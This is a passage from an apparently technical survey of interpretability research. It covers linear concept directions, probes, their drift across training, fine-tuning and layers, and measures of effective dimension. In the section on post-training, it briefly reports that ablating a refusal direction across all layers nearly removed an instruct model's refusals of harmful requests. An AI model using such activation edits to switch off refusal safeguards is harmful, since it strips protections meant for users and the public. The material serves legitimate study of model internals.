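They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they counted exactly, up to each of eight checkpoints, because the training batches can be reconstructed. For GPT-J, they estimated the counts from the whole dataset. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, since relations that were frequent enough were usually linear by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion of 2 trillion tokens. Causality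 correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone.

Merullo and colleagues state that they can't draw causal conclusions without retraining models on altered data. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, and models also know frequent facts better. But knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, yet its causality score was only 44%, and the stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, and some relations below them were still linear. Three models are too few to establish that larger models need fewer training examples.

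### When concepts become readable

Probe accuracy is often too coarse a measure to track learning. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 contrasts had a median accuracy of 65.3% on an untrained model and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint. Accuracy could therefore hardly rise at later checkpoints, even if the model was still learning.

Harder distinctions develop at different times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured how well concept vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for five grammatical phenomena. Separation generally improved during training, but the timing varied. Irregular past participles were separable early, while one of two tests of subject–verb agreement stayed near chance. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a linearly readable truth signal in Pythia-6.9B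 that emerges gradually across many layers.

Training can also make some information harder to recover with probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes on OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B became worse during training at identifying a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Their accuracy on inflection, such as past tense, stayed level or high.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for a sign that training is working on a concept before a probe can read it well. They used the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the activation, which shows the directions in which a small change would affect the error most. The method has three steps at each layer and checkpoint:

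1. Fit a linear probe for the concept. Its weights define a subspace of k dimensions.
2. Compute what share of the gradients' total squared length lies in that subspace, and divide it by k/d, the share expected for a random subspace of k dimensions in a model of width d.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm and subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

They call the result Concept Energy. A value of 1 means that the concept's subspace receives twice the share that the control's subspace does.

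Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Most concepts with discrete labels peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000. Some concepts had several peaks, which suggests that training can return to a concept after its probe score has levelled off.

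The order of events is suggestive, but the way the events are defined makes this order more likely. Choosing the first of several peaks in a curve favours an early date, whereas the probe curve has only one steepest rise to choose. The subspace is also least reliable at the early checkpoints, where the probe that defines it still performs poorly.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it moves

Developers turn a pretrained base model into an assistant by training it further. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version and with a third model that had received only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The truth direction, computed as a difference of means, was very similar in all three. On six datasets, a truth probe from the base model was 81–99% accurate on the instruct model's activations,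 always within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probe. The base model's truth vector also steered the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own vector did.

The results for refusal were different. The table shows how often the instruct model refused when Du and colleagues removed or added refusal vectors taken from the different models.

| Source of the vector | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, vector added |
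|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, adding the base model's vector raised refusals of harmless requests not only in the base model, from 1% to 59%, but also in the supervised model, from 1% to 85%. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics rather than refusal. The researchers also chose the most effective layer and token position for each vector. If those choices differed between models, some of the apparent change could come from comparing different layers.

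Fine-tuning can use distinctions that already exist in the base model. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), linear probes identified the kind of task in an instruction with over 98% accuracy, and base models already separated the kinds of task.

A concept can also stay readable while its direction moves. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that others had trained further by reinforcement learning. Probes separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.45, whether they came from differences of means or from probes. The result is weak evidence about reasoning itself, since word counts separate these texts almost as well. There were also so few examples that many different probes fit them perfectly, so some of the change in the probe directions may be estimation noise.

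How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosines above 0.96 between raw activations before and after fine-tuning, but as low as 0.557 between their sparse autoencoder features. The raw cosines could be high because all activations share a component. The feature comparison could exaggerate the change, since a small shift in the activations can switch a feature on or off.

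A direction may survive fine-tuning but lose its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that, in models with a steering edit built into their weights, fine-tuning could restore the original behaviour without reversing the edit, presumably through a different mechanism. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works.

### Rotation between layers

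Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, through the layers of 29 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and a matched one that didn't. At every layer, Henry computed the difference of means and scaled it to length one, giving a direction u. A separation score, the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each group, rises and falls with depth. Henry divided each model into segments at the low points between peaks of this score, and compared the directions at the two ends of each segment:

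agreement = |u(first layer) · u(last layer)|

The agreement averaged 0.285 over all 493 combinations of model and concept, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1, where the directions are nearly orthogonal, in 15.4%.

Two estimates of the same direction differ somewhat by chance, so Henry also measured by how much. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.970 in seven models, so sampling noise can't easily explain a value of 0.285. But Henry made this check at the layer where separation peaks and the estimate is most reliable. The direction at the start of a segment is noisier, so the fair baseline is probably lower. Even at the peak, the cosine between halves was only 0.760 in gemma-2-2b.

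The average also depends on how the method divides the layers. Longer segments leave more room for rotation, and agreement fell as segments got longer (a correlation of −0.53). The largest change between neighbouring layers hardly depended on segment length. It averaged 0.380, a turn of about 52 degrees, on a scale where 0 means no rotation and 1 means a right angle. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

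### Turning an old state or adding a new one

A direction found at an early layer can still separate positive from negative texts at a later layer, even if its cosine with the later layer's direction is low. Suppose the difference between positive and negative texts is (1, 0) at the early layer, and later layers add (0, 3) to it. The new difference is (1, 3), which is 72 degrees from the old one, close to Henry's average. A probe along (1, 0) still separates the two groups by exactly as much as before. If the later layers had instead turned (1, 0) into (0, 1), the old probe would not separate the groups at all.

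In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) used a Procrustes fit to test for this difference in 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. The fit takes the centred activations for the same tokens, X at one layer and Y at a later one, and finds the rotation R that brings XR as close as possible to Y. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

Between layers 8 and 11, where the model's prediction takes shape, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in activations. The activations also became 1.74 times as long, and rotation can't change length. Results were similar for layers 1 to 6, where rotation explained 33% of the change and the activations became 1.59 times as long. As a check, Oskin inserted an artificial rotation between two layers, and the fit recovered it completely. Oskin concludes that the model mainly adds its answer as new content rather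 than rotating earlier content into it.

The concept directions, however, turned together. Oskin fitted a rotation to ordinary token activations, without using the concepts, and then applied it to all the concept directions. The rotation predicted their arrangement at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 if they were assumed not to move. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer. This is compatible with the first result, which concerns how complete activations change over several layers, including the part that encodes the answer. The concept directions turned within a part of the space roughly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors.

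Small turns can add up to a large rotation over many layers, without a large change at any one of them. A turn of 29 degrees leaves a cosine of 0.87, and these cosines multiply if what each layer adds is at right angles to the original direction. After nine layers the cosine is 0.30, about the average that Henry found over whole segments. The two studies used different models and concepts, so the match may be a coincidence.

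### Why this isn't a change of coordinates

All layers add their updates to the same residual stream, so any rotation of coordinates that preserves the model's function must turn the directions at every layer together, leaving the angles between them unchanged. Rotating each layer differently would require an extra matrix in the residual connections, which standard transformers don't have. When a concept's direction turns between layers, the cause is therefore the network's computation rather than the choice of coordinates. To turn a concept vector by 29 degrees without changing its length, a layer has to add a vector about half as long as the original.

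Comparisons between checkpoints lack this protection, because one could rotate the fine-tuned model alone without changing its outputs, which would change every cosine between its directions and those of the base model. In practice, fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates usually remain comparable. But a cosine of 0.45 like Nabi's could mean that one concept moved relative to the others or that the whole space rotated. In that experiment, the final activations for identical texts also changed, with an average cosine of about 0.49. Oskin's method could distinguish the two explanations by fitting a rotation to activations for ordinary text in both models and checking whether it maps the old concept direction to the new one.

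Models from separate training runs have even less in common. Oskin trained two models from different random seeds and aligned them by their unembedding vectors. The two models' concept directions were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions.

### How context moves a concept

Context also changes activations, even at a fixed layer of a trained model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept:", and into five others that emphasized, for example, the feelings or typical situations a word evokes. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five other contexts minus its activation in the neutral one. If every word moved by the same vector, the difference between "king" and "queen" would stay the same and a probe would need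 only a new threshold, but if words move differently, that difference can change.

Across 23 base models, the direction of greatest variation explained only 7–15% of the variance in the displacements, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures the effect of context. However, the displacements typically lay about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions, which suggests they have more in common than the variance result indicates. Analyses of variance normally subtract the average first, which would hide this shared movement. Context therefore seems to move words in a common direction to some extent, while the rest of the movement differs from word to word.

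The individual part of each displacement varied systematically. Displacements of concrete words were closer to the average direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved shorter distances. The pattern was also partly shared between models, since similarities among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B helped predict the displacements of held-out words in three models from other families.

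A conversation can reverse what a fixed direction appears to measure. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe to answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" with inverted answers, so that the probe wouldn't simply detect which answer the model was expected to give. Then they replayed conversations, such as one in which a model discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For questions related to the conversation, the probe began to score wrong answers as more factual than right ones, while its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

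The model hadn't written these conversations, but a conversation it took part in had a similar effect. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role cued by the conversation, and they found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. So even when the direction stays fixed, the relation between its readings and the truth can change during a conversation. Testing a probe only on short, isolated questions would miss this.

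### Using a direction at another layer or checkpoint

Suppose a steering vector from one layer has a cosine of 0.285 with the concept vector at another. If we add it at the second layer, only 28.5% of its length lies along the local concept vector. If we instead remove the steering vector's direction at that layer, the local concept vector loses only about 8% of its squared length. For the nearly orthogonal cases, the loss is below 1%. These figures describe only the geometry, and the effect on the output depends on how later layers use the activations. When Du and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at one layer and removed it from every layer of the instruct model, the model almost stopped refusing harmful requests.

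Henry removed concept directions just after each segment, where rotation seems to have stopped. This suppressed the concept at the final layer more than removing them at the peak did in 69.2% of combinations. Compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it suppressed the concept more only 53.3% of the time, which is compatible with chance. Most of the advantage over the peak came from intervening later, when the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

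It is safer to estimate the direction again wherever it will be used, which takes only a few hundred texts for a difference of means. If that isn't possible, testing the old direction on labelled texts at the new layer or checkpoint is more informative than a cosine, since the direction may still work after a large rotation. Researchers who report a cosine should also give the split-half agreement, which is the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the same data. A cosine of 0.75 between two checkpoints would indicate a real change in most of the models where Henry measured this agreement, but not in gemma-2-2b, where the split-half agreement is no higher than that.

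## Measurements of effective dimension

Measurements of effective dimension estimate how many dimensions all the activations at a layer use together, whereas the studies in the previous section followed one concept direction at a time. Researchers can make these measurements without choosing or labeling any concepts, which makes them easy to repeat across layers and checkpoints but limits what they can show about concepts.

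### Dimension from variance

Two common measures depend only on how the variance of the activations divides among directions. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, collects the activations for many texts at one layer, subtracts their average and computes the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ(1), λ(2) and so on, are the variances along the principal components. The participation ratio is

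participation ratio = (sum of λ(i))² / sum of λ(i)²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives exactly k. The effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, p(i), and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−sum of p(i) · log p(i))

It also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise the two measures differ, because squaring gives large eigenvalues more influence on the participation ratio.

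Suppose the activations vary along only two axes, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The participation ratio is 10²/(81 + 1) = 1.22. The axes' shares of the variance are 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is 1.38. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives both axes a variance of 1 and raises both measures to 2. This rescaling doesn't affect what can be decoded with a linear probe, just as stretching the coordinate didn't in the toy model.

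Some papers, including *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), compute the effective rank from shares of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This gives directions with small eigenvalues more weight than using shares of the eigenvalues would, and it can change the effective rank a great deal.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank, variance shares | Effective rank, singular-value shares |
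|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 and a hundred 1s | 1.02 | 1.11 | 20 |
| A hundred 1s | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the third row, one direction dominates so strongly that the first two measures barely reflect the hundred others. An outlier coordinate whose value varies between texts could produce such a spectrum, as could the average activation if researchers don't subtract it.

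### Dimension from nearest neighbours

The other common approach uses distances between nearby points instead of the overall spread. TwoNN (two nearest neighbours) uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional region where the points are evenly spread, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the distance r₂, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a number x with probability x⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

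It follows that the logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

intrinsic dimension = n / sum of log μ(i) over all n points

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a paper on models that reason in their activations, uses an equivalent graphical method. It plots the negative logarithm of the share of points whose ratio exceeds x against log x, fits a straight line through the origin, and takes the slope as the dimension. A generalization called GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. This helps because noise can dominate the smallest distances. The data's curvature distorts the largest, so researchers look for a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

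Local and global dimension can be very different. Consider a curve that winds through 100 axes as t runs from 0 to 2π:

h(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

Each coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 100. But a single number, t, determines the position on the curve, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1 if the sample is dense. With only 20 random points, most pairs would be about equally far apart, so the estimate would be well above 1.

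A neuroscience review, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), calls the two quantities intrinsic and embedding dimensionality. They differ less for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1 and an embedding dimensionality of about 6. Intrinsic dimensionality can also be the larger one. For example, a filled ellipse with variances of 9 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.22, but TwoNN gives about 2.

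### Changes across layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of activations in five models, each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They recorded the activation at the last token of 20-token excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10 at every layer, far below the width. In four of the models, a peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between layers 17 and 23.

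Several controls suggest that the peak reflects something the models have learned. It doesn't occur in untrained models, and the dimension stays low throughout the network when the words in the texts are shuffled. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain this result. Excerpts that were nearest neighbours at the peak had mostly been far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their initial representation.

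Probes for grammar and meaning also start to work fairly well around the peak. Those probes were small neural networks, so their success doesn't show that the information was linearly readable. Cheng and colleagues also used linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic language, and these too first became viable around the peak. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

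A 2025 study by Lee and others (separate from the survey of the linear representation hypothesis) compared the two kinds of dimension during training. Karasan (2026) reports in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that the study found nonlinear intrinsic dimension tracks how texts combine meanings, while linear dimension captures more superficial properties of the input. This would make nonlinear dimension the more relevant measure of meaning, though it wouldn't show which concepts contribute to that dimension.

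Gupta and Shenk compared local and global measures of dimension in seven models. Their prompts expressed short or long time scales, as in "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon." The table gives the TwoNN dimension for the prompts with explicit short time scales, averaged over each third of the network.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Correlation with depth |
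|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | −0.83 |
| Pythia-12B | 15.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.73 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 | −0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 13.1 | 11.9 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 12.9 | 11.6 | +0.13 |

Gupta and Shenk report that local dimension falls with depth in five of the seven models while global effective rank rises. One of the five is Qwen3-14B, where the correlation is only −0.05, so four of seven would be a more cautious count. Gupta and Shenk interpret the divergence as a difference of scale, with points in deeper layers lying in lower-dimensional neighbourhoods while the whole cloud spreads over more directions. The winding curve shows that this is geometrically possible.

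The participation ratio followed yet another pattern. In most of the models, it was highest at the start of the network, fell to nearly 1 in the middle and rose slightly at the end. A value near 1 means that one direction holds almost all the variance, as in the third row of the table of eigenvalues. The middle layers can still use more than one dimension, and TwoNN estimated the local dimension there at about 10 to 13.

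Only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have a clear peak in the middle third of the layers. Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-8B don't, although Cheng and colleagues found a peak in closely related models. Part of that peak falls in the first third, and they used different texts and estimators. The height and position of the peak therefore can't be treated as fixed properties of a model family.

### Changes during training

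*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that effective rank changes in three phases during training, in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. It falls rapidly at first, then rises, then falls again. In the last phase, variance remains along the dominant directions and shrinks along others. Performance on other tasks improves markedly as this phase begins.

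The paper shows that these phases can arise simply because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the activations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Both are ordinary features of language modelling, so an expansion or contraction isn't in itself evidence that the model is acquiring or discarding particular concepts.

Whether representations expand or contract after pretraining depends on the training method. Training on example answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers expanded them, which improved results on data like the training data but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers contracted them, and the models earned more reward but gave less varied answers.

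Cheng and colleagues found that local dimension in Pythia-6.9B grew at every layer over training, whereas the effective rank of Pythia models shrinks in the last phase of training. Both can be true because effective rank is a global measure. A statement such as "training compresses the representations" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

A fall in local dimension accompanies generalization in at least one small model. *Less is More* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on addition modulo 197. Such a model can show grokking, where it memorizes its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. The training sets ranged from 10% to 50% of all possible sums. Training accuracy became almost perfect in every case, but within 60,000 steps only the models trained on more than 20% of the sums learned to solve the rest.

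The average local dimension of the training examples rose during the first few thousand steps in all these runs. It later fell sharply only in the runs that generalized, at about the time their accuracy on new sums began to rise. The training data alone could therefore be used to tell which models were generalizing, even though the models' training accuracy looked the same. The fall is better described as a sign that generalization has begun than as a prediction, the paper's term, because the two changes coincided.

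A simpler experiment suggests why dimension might fall when a network learns the structure behind its data. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks to output a new position on a line from a starting position and a step size. The input had a separate coordinate for each position, so it did not indicate which positions were neighbours. The last hidden layer showed no clear order when the largest step was short compared with the line, but when the largest step was long enough, the participation ratio dropped and the activations lay along a curve in the order of the positions.

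A network that handles long steps also handles short ones, so the ordered arrangement was always a possible solution. Ratzon and Barak attribute the change to the tendency of deep networks to learn solutions with few dimensions, combined with data in which a few directions become more useful as the steps get longer. They analyzed this mechanism in linear networks and found similar behaviour in some nonlinear ones, but didn't test language models.

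A lower dimension isn't always an improvement. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model learned to process numerical time series. Its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 while its predictions of text got worse, which the paper interprets as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. On the time series, the effective rank fell in early and late layers but rose in the middle ones. *Less is More* also found that fine-tuning a RoBERTa model on dialogues clearly lowered its local dimension on dialogues but hardly changed it on Wikipedia or Reddit texts, a difference that a single figure for the model would miss.

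### The effect of the sample

The number of texts sets a ceiling on the variance-based measures. As Vera notes, N activations can vary along at most N − 1 directions once their average has been subtracted. The 200 problems in each of Vera's experiments could therefore show at most 199 dimensions in a model with a width of 4,096. For roughly normal data, the effect on the participation ratio is approximately

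1 / measured value ≈ 1 / true value + 1 / N

With 200 texts, a cloud that filled all 4,096 dimensions equally would have a measured participation ratio of only about 191. The small sample lowers the estimate only slightly when the estimate is far below the number of texts. For example, a true value of 10 would be measured as about 9.5. Vera repeated the measurements with 25 to 200 problems and found that the main patterns were stable.

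Nearest-neighbour estimates are short of data in a different way. If 10,000 points evenly fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball with 91% of its radius contains only one of them on average. A point's nearest neighbours are then hardly nearer than the other points, so the assumption of even density has to hold over almost the entire cloud. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimate the true dimension by more as it increases.

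The choice of words can even change which part of speech has the higher dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) measured the dimension of Qwen3-8B's activations for 10,000 occurrences of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions in context. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When both groups had 25 different words, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

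The reason is that occurrences of the same word cluster together. GRIDE compared each point with its 64th and 128th neighbours. Prepositions occurred about 230 times each on average, so both neighbours could be occurrences of the same preposition, and the estimate measured how context changes one word. Nouns occurred only about four times each, so both neighbours had to be other nouns, and the estimate measured how nouns differ from one another. The first comparison was therefore between two different quantities.

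Osman and colleagues give a simple rule for when this change happens. With N samples divided equally among n words and a neighbourhood of k points, it begins at

n = N / k

For 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours, the rule places the change at 78 words. It located the change correctly in all eight models tested and with a second estimator. A peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the change, which supports the finding of Cheng and colleagues. Near the change, a sharp second peak appeared in the last layers. This peak was an artefact, because words cluster less tightly in those layers and the neighbours begin to include other words.

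Repetition may also explain why Gupta and Shenk found a local dimension of only about 2 in the Qwen models for one set of prompts that gave no time scale. Adding a phrase that implied a time scale raised the dimension to between 12 and 14, and they conclude that the time scale restores the missing dimensions. But the original prompts were short openings such as "The individual is", and only 711 of the 7,064 were distinct. Adding any varied set of endings might have raised the dimension as much.

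Finally, none of these measures indicates how widely the points are spread. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined sentence embeddings of metaphors that language models had written about twelve topics. About 80% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Time was the least varied topic by the average similarity of each model's answers, but it had one of the two highest values for both effective rank and participation ratio. Both values were high because the differences between the river metaphors, though small, pointed in many directions, and both measures divide out the total variance.

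### Whether true dimension can rise between layers

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to layer profiles. The dimension that TwoNN and GRIDE aim to estimate is the rate at which the share of data within a small distance r grows with r. Most neural network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they increase the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor C. All the data within r of an input therefore end up within C·r of its output, so the output neighbourhood contains at least as much data as the input neighbourhood. Because this holds as r shrinks, the layer cannot increase the dimension.

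But the estimates do increase, including in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the profiles don't track the true dimension, even approximately or in relative terms.

Their argument is stronger for image networks than for language models, because it applies to everything a layer receives, and studies of language models usually measure only the last token. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to that position, so the dimension there can rise without violating the theorem. For example, if the last token starts with one variable and attention adds another from an earlier token, its dimension rises from 1 to 2, although the dimension of all the tokens together stays the same.

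The strict definition of dimension doesn't suit language models well. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so their activations form a finite set of points, which has dimension 0. The estimates are better understood as describing a sample at a certain distance scale. The peak found by Cheng and colleagues can still reflect a real change in how texts are arranged at that scale, but it isn't a count of the independent variables that the model represents.

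### Karasan's test with rotated models

Parallel analysis is a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. It compares the data with a scrambled version in three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the data.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate separately across the data points, which removes the correlations between coordinates. Repeat this many times and record the eigenvalues.
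3. Starting with the largest, count the real eigenvalues that exceed the 95th percentile of their scrambled counterparts, and stop at the first that doesn't.

Rotating the model changes the count, but not the model's outputs or the eigenvalues of the real data. Suppose all the variation lies along one direction. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling only reorders the values, so the shuffled data have the same largest eigenvalue and the count is 0. If we rotate the direction to (0.71, 0.71), shuffling breaks the link between the two coordinates. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data then falls to little more than half the real one, and with enough data points the count becomes 1.

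Karasan tested this on five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using passages that did or didn't contain the evidence needed to answer a question. In the cleanest comparison, a rotation that preserved the model's function changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, although the eigenvalues of the real data were the same apart from rounding. In a separate control with unrotated models, new random shuffles changed the count for only 74 of 1,200.

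Most of the changes were small. In the main experiment, which also standardized the coordinates, the number of selected components changed by a median of 2, compared with a median of 39 selected before rotation. But Karasan used the selected components to classify whether a passage contained the evidence, and in the median comparison rotation changed 26% of these decisions. In the control, new shuffles without a rotation changed none. Two alternative scores that don't depend on the choice of axes distinguished the passages about as well as the original one did.

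The participation ratio, effective rank and TwoNN give the same values after any rotation, so these results don't count against them. The results do affect common ways of preparing the data. For example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes any of these measures depend on the model's axes. Karasan also proves that the problem goes beyond parallel analysis, because no method that uses only the activations can keep the exact set of values in every coordinate, remove the correlations between coordinates and treat all rotated versions of the data alike.

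### What dimension implies for concept directions

Effective dimension can be lower or higher than the number of concepts represented. Superposition can make it lower. The toy model represents five features in two dimensions, so its participation ratio cannot exceed 2. The winding curve is an example of the higher case, because it represents one variable but has a participation ratio of 100.

A concept can also make almost no difference to the estimate. In the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 10,000 and a hundred of 1, the coordinate along one of the small directions could be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. That direction would hold about 0.01% of the variance, but a linear probe could read truth from it perfectly. A researcher who kept only enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance would keep only the large one and lose the concept.

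The dimension also doesn't show whether a concept is linear. In the Othello example, a linear probe can separate "mine" from "yours" but not black from white. Both pairs of labels describe the same activations, so any measure of dimension that ignores the labels gives the same result for both and can't distinguish a linear concept from a nonlinear one. Guda's estimates of the dimensions around a predicted token have the same limitation.

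The participation ratio does have one direct use for concept directions, which is to set a better baseline for cosines. Suppose we split the texts into two groups at random and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. We then do the same with another random split. The two resulting vectors, v and w, represent no concept, but both tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. Their typical squared cosine is roughly

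average of (v · w)² / (average of |v|²)² = sum of λ(i)² / (sum of λ(i))² = 1 / participation ratio

When the participation ratio is 25, the cosine between two meaningless difference vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. The usual baseline, random directions in 4,096 dimensions, gives 0.016. A cosine of 0.15 between two concept vectors is therefore within the range expected by chance, although it would look like strong evidence of a relationship against the usual baseline. Whitening restores that baseline by raising the participation ratio to the full 4,096.
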